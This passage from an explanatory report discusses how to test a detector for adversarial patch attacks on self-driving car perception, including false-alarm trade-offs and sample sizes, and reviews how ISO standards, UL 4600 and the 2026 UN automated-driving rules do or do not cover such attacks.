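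The check can flag nearly every attacked frame and still fail this test if the alarms come too late to prevent collisions. It also fails if it causes more collisions on ordinary drives than it prevents under attack. Suppose again that an attack happens once in 10,000 hours, and that the check prevents a collision in half of the attacks, or one every 20,000 hours. At one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the car has 20 false alarms in that time, so the check does more harm than good if more than one in 20 leads to an equally serious collision. At 58 false alarms an hour, the limit is about one in 1.2 million.

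Small tests can't reliably show whether the check reduces collisions. If 30 of 100 attacked runs end in a collision without the check and 20 of 100 with it, chance could explain the difference. With 120 and 80 collisions in 400 runs each, chance is very unlikely to explain it. If no collisions occur in 100 runs with the check, the true rate could still be 3 percent.

Near misses give testers more data when collisions are rare. According to an October 2026 summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the European Commission presented research on near-miss measures based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance. Time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) scored 0.832. A builder could report both measures alongside the collision count.

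### What the industry standards ask for

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed processor or a software bug. The builder rates each hazard by its severity, how often the car is exposed to it and how well people can control it. A higher rating means stricter development rules. If the check shares a computer with less critical software, the builder must show that this software can't interfere with the check, and the timing test supplies part of the evidence. For the most critical functions, the standard gives a target of less than one dangerous hardware failure per 100 million hours. That target doesn't apply when a neural network runs as designed but misses a pedestrian.

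ISO 21448 (2022) covers that second case, in which nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the scene. The builder has to search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, set acceptance criteria, and test for hazards nobody has yet identified. The harmless-scene and closed-loop tests fit these requirements well. The standard leaves deliberate attacks to cyber security rules, so it covers a fence that happens to confuse stereo cameras but not an attacker's projection of the same pattern.

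ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is a preliminary specification for AI components in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements, control of the training data, an argument supported by evidence, and monitoring after release. Its scope lists inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults as causes of risk, but not attacks.

UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, and indicators that show whether the argument still holds on the road. False alarms per 1,000 hours and late verdicts would be suitable indicators for a check. The safety case must address security, but UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a test with adversarial patches or a maximum false-alarm rate.

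### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. An official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected them to enter into force in January 2027. They exist in two versions with the same technical basis:

- UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and Britain. It will bind each member that applies it, and a vehicle approved in one such country can be sold in the others. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) explains that members can opt out by notifying the UN.
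- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each country is expected to begin adopting all or part of it, or explain in writing why it can't.

The rules require a safety case and an audited safety management system. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview of the drafts, says manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They are expected to test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and authorities will review the evidence. According to UN News (2026), virtual test tools must also meet credibility criteria, which matter for any closed-loop test in a simulator.

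Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules depend more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A manufacturer therefore has to propose and defend its own limits for missed attacks and false alarms. The draft guidance does include thresholds for reporting critical events after a vehicle goes on sale (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Its drafters hope the forum will adopt it in March 2027.

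Systems that require constant human supervision are outside the rules. This excludes the level 2 assistance planned for the Mercedes-Benz CLA.

### Whether the rules cover attacks on perception

The UN drafts require cyber security measures in general terms. A separate rule, UN Regulation No. 155, covers vehicle cyber security in detail and corresponds closely to the standard ISO 21434, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, defines a threat as "a potential cause of an unwanted incident" that may result in harm, which includes a printed patch on a bus shelter.

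The regulation's list of example threats seems to focus on attacks that involve the car's software or communications. A British proposal from April 2026 to revise it, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), names false messages, injected code, altered data, viruses and unauthorised access. Neither the summary nor GlobalAutoRegs' September 2026 list of the UN cyber security group's current work mentions changes to the scene in front of the camera.

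A second phase of work on the automated driving rules has begun, with draft amendments due by January 2029. Japan has asked the group to consider end-to-end systems, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. The published summary of the work items includes end-to-end AI but not attacks on perception. In the United States, which has no binding federal safety rule for automated driving, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and plans to accept comments until July 2027. The guidance's proposed chapters include safety cases and testing, but none is devoted to cyber security.

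A builder can write the missing requirement into the safety case. The safety case could require, for example, that testers with full knowledge of the check design 100 separate patches and that none causes a collision in the closed-loop test. By the rule of three, a pass would show with 95 percent confidence that the collision rate is below about 3 percent, but only for patches designed with similar methods and effort.
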